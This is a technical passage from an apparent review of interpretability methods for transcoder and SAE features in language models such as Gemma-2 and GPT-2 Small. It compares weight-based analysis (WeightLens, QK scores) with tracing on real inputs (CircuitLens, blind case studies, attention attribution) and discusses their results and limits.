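Each raw attention score depends on pairs of features, so explaining where a head attends leads to what the group calls a quadratic explosion. A head in layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B can receive information from ten earlier transcoders, each with 16,384 features. That gives 163,840 possible features on each of the query and key sides, or about 27 billion pairs for a single head. Analysing heads one at a time may also be misleading, because attention to the right word may be spread across several heads.

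The search can sometimes be smaller than these numbers, because most combinations are irrelevant and could be skipped. For example, for a feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the embedding projection gives the current tokens with the strongest direct effect, and the fixed vector $W_{OV}^T f$ gives the strongest earlier tokens for each head. Pairing the top 50 current tokens with the top 50 earlier tokens for each of the 12 heads would take $50 \times 50 \times 12 = 30{,}000$ two-token inputs, instead of 2.5 billion.

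WeightLens doesn't test pairs of words, but an extension that did might find features that depend only on the current word and the one before it, such as one that fires on "Penh" after "Phnom". Each pair would need neutral text in front of it, because models treat the first position unusually. The search would still miss features that depend on three or more words, or whose inputs are individually weak. It would also be less reliable in later layers, where attention heads receive much more than token embeddings. With so many tests, some pairs would activate the feature by chance.

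### A feature whose weights only hint at its meaning

In Gemma's middle layers, where WeightLens covers the fewest features, a search can produce plausible candidates without a reliable way to check them. One example is L12F3146, a layer 12 feature that Neuronpedia describes as responding to words about a process or methodology. Golimblevskaia and colleagues say that the weights alone reveal some meaningful structure for this feature, but that inspecting them provides no principled way to separate that structure from noise.

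The Neuronpedia label makes the meaningful connections easier to recognise, but it comes from text that activated the feature. Someone with only the weights would see relevant and irrelevant connections mixed together, and could reach a different interpretation by selecting different ones. A coherent group of tokens is some evidence for an interpretation, but a long list of connections will often contain a few that seem related by chance.

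For a token-based feature, validation can remove the wrong tokens. For example, the feature for insects that live on plants also had a strong connection to an earlier feature for questions and FAQ pages, and validation removed the unrelated tokens. For a feature that needs context, the same test may remove the right tokens along with the wrong ones, so neither keeping nor discarding the tokens that fail is safe.

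### Reading attention roles from the QK weights

Weights can still reveal something about features that have no useful token list. In their second experiment, Liu and Deng used QK weights to find SAE features that influence where the next layer attends. For each head, they computed a raw score for every pair of query and key features. They then applied a softmax to each query feature's scores, as if all the SAE's features were available as keys at once.

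They looked for two kinds of feature:

- **Query specialists** give more than 95% of their simulated attention to ten or fewer features, in at least one head.
- **Key hubs** receive an average of more than 25% of the attention from each of the ten features that attend to them most, in at least one head.

A query specialist affects what its own position looks for. A key hub makes its position more attractive to later positions. Averaged over layers, the shares of features that qualified were:

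| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These shares depend considerably on the cutoffs, rising to 69%, 80% and 29% when the query cutoff is 25% instead of 95%. Llama's SAEs also have 32,768 features each, twice as many as Gemma-2-9B's, so each feature is compared against more others.

The simulation differs from a real run of the model in ways that could raise or lower the shares. A real text might activate only a few hundred features, so competition among all features is unrealistically strict. But Liu and Deng normalise each decoder vector as if it were the entire residual stream, which can make its scores larger than they would be in a mixture. Their formula also has no rotary term, so it gives the score at distance zero.

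In both Gemma models, the average raw scores are negative in early and late layers and strongly positive in the middle layers. In Llama they are negative almost everywhere, but their magnitude is also largest in the middle layers. Liu and Deng point out that adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax, so Llama's negative averages need not mean weak attention for its features. The same reasoning weakens the Gemma result, since a high average doesn't show that a feature directs more attention to some keys than to others.

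The counts of specialists and hubs are more informative because Liu and Deng computed them after the softmax. In Gemma, the counts rise and fall every two layers, matching the model's alternation between local and full attention. They don't oscillate in Llama, which lacks this alternation. This is good evidence that the weights reflect something about the model's design.

Liu and Deng tested these predictions the same way they tested their predictions about output tokens. They switched off up to 100 specialists or hubs in each tested layer and compared each with a matched feature that had neither role. The ranges below cover all these layers.

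| | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Measured change | Where the feature's position attends (KL divergence) | Average attention from later positions |
| Median for chosen features | 0.010–0.246 | 0.0001–0.0029 |
| Median for matched features | 0.00004–0.0017 | 0.00001–0.0002 |
| Median ratio within pairs | 43–2,161 | 9–37 |
| Pairs in which the chosen feature had the larger effect | 93–100% | 88–98% |

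The chosen features had a much larger effect than their matches in every layer, but some of the ratios are large because the matched features had almost no effect. The biggest median change for key hubs was only 0.29 percentage points of attention, although averaging over 50 to 80 later positions could hide larger changes at a few of them. As in the output-token experiment, the paired features also differed in activation strength. The hub results measure the size of the change but not its direction, so they don't confirm that hubs always attract attention.

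A third experiment suggests that these attention roles partly make up for missing token lists. In the Gemma models, features without coherent output tokens tended to have stronger attention scores, although the two groups overlapped substantially. Later layers of Llama followed the same pattern. In its early layers, features with coherent input tokens sometimes had stronger scores, perhaps because attention does much of the processing of incoming words there.

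All of these measurements use the feature's decoder vector to predict how the feature will steer the next layer's attention once it has fired. They don't identify the context that made it fire. For example, a query specialist might help the model find the subject of a sentence, but knowing this wouldn't tell us which words activate the feature.

Finding the context would require running the calculation in the other direction, starting with the attention heads that feed the feature and searching for pairs of earlier features that make those heads attend to useful positions. Liu and Deng's scores could suggest such pairs, and the same projections would work with transcoder decoder vectors. But a high score matters only if one feature is active at the current position while the other is active at an earlier one, and the scores can't show how often that happens.

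### A limit of practice or of principle?

The problems with attention, combined inputs and sheer numbers are practical. A language model's weights determine how strongly a feature fires on every possible input. Because the vocabulary and the maximum text length are finite, one could in principle list every input and the feature's response to it, but the list would be far too long to produce or read.

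Better methods could make some context-dependent features readable without listing every input. Ameisen and colleagues suggest training interpretable replacements for attention layers, much as transcoders replace MLP layers. For instance, if a replacement had one unit for "the word that followed this one earlier", a virtual weight from that unit could stand for an enormous number of word pairs. Turner and colleagues also hope for better units, but warn that researchers would still need to explain competition in the softmax and interactions between routes.

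Weights alone also can't show what a feature typically does, because they determine how it responds to each pattern but not how often each pattern occurs. Suppose a feature fires equally strongly on "v" between two surnames in the title of a court case and on "v" between two football teams. It would look like a court-case feature in a collection of legal documents and like a football feature in a collection of sports reports, even though its weights are the same in both.

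Weights alone cannot show how a feature is typically used, even in principle, because typical use depends on the inputs as well as the model. Whether a connection is interference can also depend on the inputs. For example, the weight from "IN" to "utions" in Turner and colleagues' model is harmful, but it could be useful in text where "utions" often followed "IN".

Arithmetic is an exception, but it is consistent with this account. Ameisen and colleagues could interpret most connections between addition features, but by choosing the problems they had supplied the information about inputs that is missing from the weights.

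A language model's weights contain indirect evidence about which inputs occur, because the model is trained to predict likely text. Researchers could generate text with the model instead of using an outside dataset, but this would require running the model at length. The sample would also reflect the model's mistakes, and features for rare contexts might seldom fire in it. Even with a good sample, researchers would still have to work out which earlier words made each feature fire.

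## Explaining context-dependent features by tracing real inputs

Researchers can find out which earlier words made a feature fire by running the model on a text that activates it. The run provides the attention scores and activations, which can't be determined from the weights alone, so they can trace the feature's activation back to particular tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues did this by hand for nine features. CircuitLens, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues introduced alongside WeightLens, automates the tracing and uses a language model to describe the results.

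### Guessing a feature's meaning without reading the text

Dunefsky and colleagues picked random features from the transcoder in layer 8 of GPT2-small and tried to work out what each one responds to without reading any text that activates it. They called these blind case studies. The aim was to avoid confirmation bias, since someone who has already read the activating texts may look only for connections that fit them. The studies had three rules:

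1. The analysts could not see the tokens in any prompt, and could refer to prompts and tokens only by number.
2. They could run the model on the hidden prompts and use the resulting activations and circuits.
3. They could use anything computed from weights alone, including embedding projections.

The studies therefore did not rely on weights alone, but the analysts still needed weights to interpret what they found. For example, they could tell from a run that feature 13196 in layer 0 had contributed, but they needed its embedding projection to tell that it responds to years.

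Features in layer 0 often respond to single tokens, so a list of the active ones can nearly spell out the prompt. Seven of the nine studies therefore followed a stricter version, in which the analysts could not use the activations of layer-0 features on the hidden prompts. They could still look up which layer-0 features had strong virtual weights to a later feature.

### Tracing the citation feature

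Feature 355, which fires on semicolons inside citations, was one of the two studied under the ordinary rules. The analysts ran the model on 12,800 prompts and found 11 on which the feature's activation exceeded 11. They chose one where the feature fired on token 37 and traced the largest contributions backwards.

| Token | What the trace found | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| 31 | A layer-0 feature whose top token is an opening bracket | Opening bracket |
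| 35 | A layer-6 feature with strong virtual weights from layer-0 features for Eastern European and English surnames | Surname |
| 36 | A layer-0 feature for years such as 1973 and 1967 | Year |
| 37 | Two layer-0 features for semicolons | Semicolon |

A second prompt also had an opening bracket and a year, and an earlier feature whose top tokens included "Accessed", "Neuroscience" and "Springer". The analysts guessed that feature 355 fires on semicolons in academic citations. When they then read the texts, the first prompt contained "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)", and the other top examples also fitted the guess.

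Many of those examples had a comma before the year, but no comma feature had appeared in the traces. To check whether this was a mistake, the analysts compared "(Leisman, 1976;" with the same text without the comma. Removing the comma only lowered the activation from 12.5 to 12.1. Someone describing the feature from the examples could easily have said it depended on the comma, so here the trace was more accurate than reading the texts would have been.

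When the analysts replaced all the earlier MLP layers with transcoders in the same test, the feature's activation fell by more than half, to about 4.9 on both versions. The feature still responded to the citation. A trace through transcoder features can therefore identify the right pattern but miss much of what drives the feature.

### Successes and failures

Dunefsky and colleagues counted five successes, two partial successes and two failures.

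| Feature | Guess | What the texts showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 355 | Semicolons in academic citations | The same | Success |
| 1447 | The single token "All" | The same | Success |
| 6569 | "Said" or "told" in an interview | The same | Success |
| 4911 | "Though" or "although" at the beginning of a clause | The same | Success |
| 6414 | Mostly uninterpretable, sometimes Cyrillic text | The same | Success |
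| 235 | Past-tense synonyms of "to catch" | Forms of "caught" | Mostly a success |
| 2725 | Not offering or providing things, perhaps in legal text | Not offering or providing things in general | Mostly a success |
| 479 | Phrases like "with a total estimated" | A local context feature | Failure |
| 9030 | "Biology" as a subject of study | Scientific subjects such as chemistry and economics | Failure |

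The total overstates the results for context-dependent features. One success, the "All" feature, hardly depends on context. The largest contribution from an earlier token was 0.23, compared with 3.5 from a feature on the current token. Another success was correctly predicting that a feature would make little sense. That leaves three clear successes involving context. The researchers also judged the outcomes themselves.

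Feature 479 received much of its input through attention heads, and the analysts found traces through attention harder to interpret. All three prompts they studied suggested that the feature responds to estimates of a quantity. This guess matched many of the strongest activations but not many of the weaker ones, where the feature behaved quite differently.

The guesses about "biology" and "caught" were wrong about how far the pattern extends, one too narrow and the other too broad. A trace explains a single activation, so a few traces can show that a feature responds to "biology" without showing whether it also responds to "chemistry".

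The "caught" feature also depends on grammar. It fired at 20.0 on "He was caught" but only 0.8 on "He caught the ball". When transcoders replaced the earlier MLP layers, its activations were 16.5 and 9.0, so the transcoders had lost much of this distinction and a trace through them could not have fully explained it.

### Using a trace to choose which weights to read

Running the model can also narrow the search through the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues studied how GPT2-small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a later year. They ran the model on 100 versions of this sentence, one for each two-digit ending of the first year. The traces showed that attention head 1 in layer 9 carried information about the year to features in layer 10.

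Identifying the head made it possible to compute the virtual weights that pass through it from every layer-0 feature to the layer-10 features. The strongest connections came from layer-0 features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens. This is unlikely to be chance, because only 100 of GPT-2's more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. The projections also suggested that the layer-10 features respond to years in a certain range and promote the years that follow.

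Without the runs, the researchers would have had to search all the possible routes for this one. But they could choose suitable prompts only because they already knew the task. For a feature with an unknown function, they would first have to find texts that activate it.

### How CircuitLens traces and masks text

CircuitLens gives parts of the activating texts to the language model that writes the descriptions, so it does not follow the blind rules. It first runs the model being interpreted over a corpus and records each feature's strongest activation in every sample. It then selects 100 samples per feature from the whole range of activation strengths.

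Since most activations are weak, a purely random selection would contain few strong ones. CircuitLens therefore divides the activations into 20 bins and gives each activation in a bin of $n_b$ the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{n_b^{0.9}}.$$

A bin's total weight is then $n_b^{0.1}$, so a bin with 10,000 activations is only about twice as likely to supply the first sample as a bin with 10. The paper calls these quantile bins, but quantile bins normally contain equal numbers of activations, which would make the weighting pointless. The bins presumably divide the range of activation strengths instead.

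For each selected sample, CircuitLens calculates how much each earlier token contributed to the feature through each attention head. It keeps the head-token pairs with outlier contributions and masks the rest of the text. In one sample, a Gemma feature fires on "on" after "Subsequent work in this direction shall be conducted". The masked version keeps only "work", "conducted" and "on", so the language model doesn't have to infer which earlier words mattered.

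The calculation credits a position in the text, but by the middle layers, the residual stream at that position also contains information that attention has copied from other words. If a feature responds to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, an attention head may read information about both words from the position of "Sally". The masked text could then omit "Aunt".

CircuitLens also can't trace a feature's activation to anything in an earlier sentence, because Golimblevskaia and colleagues split their text into single sentences before running the model.

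### Finding the output tokens a feature influences

In its full version, CircuitLens also has the model continue each sample for up to 15 tokens. For each generated token $y$, it calculates the feature's contribution to the logit,

$$z\, f_{\text{dec}} \cdot \big(J\, W_U[y]\big),$$

where $z$ is the feature's activation, $W_U[y]$ is the output vector for $y$, and $J$ is the Jacobian with attention and other nonlinearities frozen, here written to act on the output vector. Unlike the unembedding projection, this calculation includes the part of the feature's effect that passes through later attention heads.

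Features in early layers rarely contributed directly to the output, and when they did, they usually affected only the next token. Features in later layers also mostly affected the next token, but some affected phrases several tokens long.

### Grouping samples by their circuits

A feature may respond to several unrelated patterns, and a description of all 100 samples together could miss some of them. CircuitLens therefore groups the samples by what made the feature fire. For each sample $A$, it makes a set $S_A$ of the earlier features and attention heads that contributed strongly. Each head's entry also records how far back it attended. CircuitLens drops any feature or head that appears in too few samples, then compares each pair of sets by their Jaccard similarity:

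$$J(A,B) = \frac{|S_A \cap S_B|}{|S_A \cup S_B|}$$

If two samples have four contributors each and share three of them, they have five different contributors in total, so their similarity is 3/5. A clustering algorithm called DBSCAN then groups samples that have enough close neighbours and leaves isolated samples out. It doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance.

A language model writes a sentence describing each group, based on the group's masked texts. Its instructions are to look for repeated words, punctuation and grammatical patterns before considering meaning. It can report that it found no concept. Finally, it merges the group descriptions into one sentence of fewer than 30 words.

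### Two context-dependent features in Gemma

L12F619, a feature in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, fires on words for many different things, and highlighting these words shows no clear pattern. The tokens that contributed through attention include earlier mentions of the same thing and words such as "the", "this", "former" and "latter". These tokens show that each highlighted word refers to something the text has already mentioned or treats as known.

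A list of activating tokens could not describe this feature, because almost any noun can refer back to something. In the invented sentence "The buyer sued the supplier, and the supplier appealed", highlighting the tokens where the feature activates would mark only the second "supplier". A trace could also show the first "supplier", which makes the second a repeated reference.

L21F91 fires on the word "on" and on certain verbs, but it mainly promotes phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on". After "conducted on", it helps the model continue with "the basis of". After a sentence about a proposed mechanism, it helps the model write "is based on" in a new sentence about that mechanism. The activating tokens have little in common, so the feature is easier to understand from what it promotes.

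Golimblevskaia and colleagues chose these features as examples, and a person had to recognise the pattern across several groups of samples from L12F619. These examples therefore show that tracing can reveal a pattern, but not how often the automatic descriptions succeed.

### How the groups depend on the settings

Grouping samples also helps explain another feature, L21F612. One group comes from anatomical texts, where the feature often fires on ordinary words such as "our" and "in" but helps the model produce the names of body parts. After "flexion in", for example, the model continues with "knee". A second group involves dashes, and its circuits include several earlier features for dashes. A third involves medical abbreviations. A description based only on the strongest activations would probably cover just the most common group.

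But CircuitLens can also divide a feature that has a single meaning. One such feature responds to colours, especially those of clothes. With the eps setting at 0.7, the algorithm grouped white clothing separately from green or black containers, and left out white flowers and a grey mouse. At 0.8, it put all the samples in one group, which Golimblevskaia and colleagues considered the clearer interpretation.

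The setting is the greatest distance at which two samples count as neighbours. If distance is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, as is usual, neighbours must have a similarity of at least 0.3 at the stricter setting and 0.2 at the looser one. Two samples with ten contributors each would then have to share at least five contributors at the stricter setting and four at the looser one. The paper used the stricter setting, 0.7, for its main results. It calls the algorithm DBSCAN in the main text and HDBSCAN, a related method, in the appendix.

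Some contributors may also make unrelated samples look similar. Three dense features that nobody could interpret appeared in most of the circuits for L21F612 and all of those for the colour feature. Two samples with six contributors each would count as neighbours at the stricter setting even if they shared only these three, because 3 of their 9 distinct contributors would match, which is above the 0.3 threshold. CircuitLens removes rare contributors but not common ones. Recording the exact distance of each attended word can have the opposite effect, separating samples that differ only in how far back the same word occurs.

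The number of groups is therefore an unreliable measure of how many meanings a feature has. It averaged 1.05 per feature in layer 0, 4.5 in layer 7, 2.8 in layer 12 and 2.95 in layer 21. Golimblevskaia and colleagues see clear polysemanticity in layer 7, but some of the groups there may be parts of a single pattern. Layer 12 had the most features for which the algorithm found no groups.

### Scores for CircuitLens descriptions

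The main version of CircuitLens used a corpus of 24 million tokens. Another version used the same 2.3 billion tokens as MaxAct\*, the activation-based baseline, and also sampled from the strongest activations. The table shows clarity in layers 7 and 12, then averages over the ten layers tested. The paper does not report these averages.

| Description | Tokens of text | Clarity, layer 7 | Clarity, layer 12 | Average clarity | Average responsiveness | Average purity |
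|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLens, inputs only | 24 million | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| CircuitLens, full | 24 million | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens, full, with WeightLens tokens | 24 million | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens, inputs only | 2.3 billion | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens, full | 2.3 billion | 0.64 | 0.27 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
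| MaxAct\* | 2.3 billion | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Neuronpedia | Not stated | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.61 |

On the large corpus, the full version of CircuitLens had higher clarity than MaxAct\* in all ten layers and higher responsiveness in nine, while purity was about the same. This is the fairest comparison because both methods drew on the same text and sampled from the top.

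This comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from tracing, because CircuitLens also groups the samples and uses different instructions, which tell the language model to name repeated tokens exactly. Descriptions that name particular words tend to score well on clarity, as WeightLens's did. Giving unmasked text to the same language model with the same instructions would help isolate the effect of tracing.

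On the small corpus, CircuitLens matched MaxAct\* on average clarity using about a hundredth of the text, but its responsiveness and purity were much lower. Golimblevskaia and colleagues argue that sampling from a feature's whole activation range gives a more faithful picture of it than sampling from the top activations. The scores are not evidence for or against this, because the two versions differ in both sampling and corpus size.

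Layer 12, where WeightLens finds the fewest token-based features, is the hardest test. CircuitLens improved on MaxAct\* there with either corpus, but its best clarity score was only 0.27. For most features, a language model still couldn't use the CircuitLens description to write text that reliably activated the feature. Using about a hundred times as much text raised the score by only 0.03, so a shortage of examples is probably not the main problem.

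### What WeightLens and the output tokens add

Adding WeightLens tokens raised average clarity on the small corpus from 0.43 to 0.51. The gain averaged 0.13 in layers 4, 10, 15 and 23, where the sample seems to consist mostly of features with a validated token. It averaged 0.04 in the other six layers and was only 0.01 in layer 12. The two methods therefore complement each other across a whole transcoder, but WeightLens adds little for the features that depend most on context.

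CircuitLens's overall averages also depend on which features were sampled, because in four of the ten layers most of the sampled features are token-based. The paper doesn't report separate scores for features without a validated token, which would most directly test how well tracing explains context-dependent features.

Adding output tokens increased average clarity by only 0.02 or 0.03. Clarity measures what activates a feature, so identifying what a feature like L21F91 promotes does little to raise the score. It should raise faithfulness, but faithfulness stayed between 0.02 and 0.07 for every method and layer.

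### The cost of tracing

Golimblevskaia and colleagues measured the cost on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

| Stage | Features | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Recording activations on 24 million tokens | All | 5 |
| Tracing inputs and grouping samples | 1,000 | 8 |
| Tracing effects on 5 output tokens | 1,000 | 4 more |
| Tracing effects on 15 output tokens | 1,000 | 12 more |

The recorded activations take up about 12 gigabytes per layer, and later analyses can reuse them. Tracing time grows with the number of features. Gemma-2-2B's transcoders have about 426,000 features, so tracing inputs for all of them would take roughly 3,400 GPU-hours, or 142 days on one GPU. With 15 output tokens, it would take about 8,500 GPU-hours. These estimates exclude the compute used by the language model that writes the descriptions.

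CircuitLens also requires a corpus and an explainer model, both of which WeightLens was designed to avoid. Masking makes the explainer's task easier, but the description still depends on the explainer's interpretation.

### When frozen attention hides the explanation

CircuitLens can show that an attention head copied information from a word, but not why the head attended to that word. It takes the attention scores from the run as given, as Dunefsky and colleagues did. They defended this by arguing that what a head copies is informative even when we don't know why it attended there.

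An attribution graph can leave out why a model chose its answer, which for some behaviours is the most important part. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which of three years World War II ended in. Their graph traced the answer "B" to features on the option labelled B, but it didn't show how the model identified that option's year, 1945, as correct. They found many cases in which this limitation made the graphs essentially useless.

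Recent research still has this problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes the attention scores in its transcoder circuits, and the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that graphs of this kind do not explain what determines where the model attends.

### Attributing attention to pairs of features

*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends attribution graphs to explain attention scores. It splits each raw score into contributions from pairs of features. Liu and Deng use the same split on weights alone, where they have to cover all possible pairs, but on a real input only the active features contribute. If 100 features are active at each position, that leaves 10,000 pairs per head to consider instead of billions.

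Suppose "yellow" is active at strength 2 at the position a head is attending from, and "banana" is active at strength 3 at a position it might attend to. If the fixed weight between them is 0.5, the pair adds $2 \times 3 \times 0.5 = 3$ to the raw score. A "red" feature with a weight of −0.4 to "banana" would subtract 2.4 at the same strengths. The raw score is the sum of all the pairs' contributions, plus terms for biases and the SAEs' errors.

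These numbers are invented, but they resemble a mechanism that the group found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the graph led back to rather generic features on the word "banana", which didn't explain the different answers. The difference was in the attention heads, where one set attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched and another set did so when they didn't.

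To test this, Kamath and colleagues strengthened a "red" feature and suppressed a "yellow" one, only in the input used to compute the attention heads' queries. The model's answer about the yellow banana changed from yes to no. Masked text from a feature for mismatched statements might contain "banana" and "red", but only an analysis like this would show that the mismatch between them activates the feature.

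For the multiple-choice question, the group found that the heads favoured positions with a "correct answer" feature. Changing which option had that feature changed the model's answer. They couldn't fully explain how the model recognised the correct year, because error nodes hid that part of the computation.

To explain attention this way, the group first had to determine which heads carried each link, but the number of possible chains of heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two transcoder features. They solved this by replacing the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer, so that each link crosses only one layer of heads. Links through MLP layers then depend on the input again, so this method loses the fixed connections that motivated transcoders. Alternatives that kept transcoders accumulated too much error.

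The method also explains raw attention scores but not how positions compete for attention. A head may attend to one word because every alternative scored lower, and researchers still have to find such cases by hand. The results come from selected prompts, and the group doesn't expect a head to play the same role on all texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining heads across a wide range of texts, which could help check this.

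### Other ways to explain where heads attend

Measuring the final attention pattern takes the competition into account. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) does this for trained replacement heads by removing a feature from the input to a head's queries or keys, recalculating the attention pattern and measuring the change. It repeats this over a million tokens and keeps the largest change. This identifies features that can redirect a head, though their typical effect may be much smaller.

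*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) adds a training stage that makes attention sparser, which leaves fewer links to explain. In one example, the model had to give the opposite of "large". Five attention links in late layers, all from the same earlier position to the same later one, carried 80% of the influence from a group of "large" features to the answer "small". Features for "opposite" and "large" determined which position the heads attended to, much as Kamath and colleagues had found for antonyms in an ordinary model.

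Researchers can also analyse attention without SAEs or transcoders. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares queries and keys across contrasting conditions to find the directions in which they match. In large language models, it found interpretable directions for categories of meaning and for binding, which is how a model tracks which items belong together. These directions could show what a head attends to, but to explain a particular transcoder feature, researchers would still need to trace which heads contributed to it.
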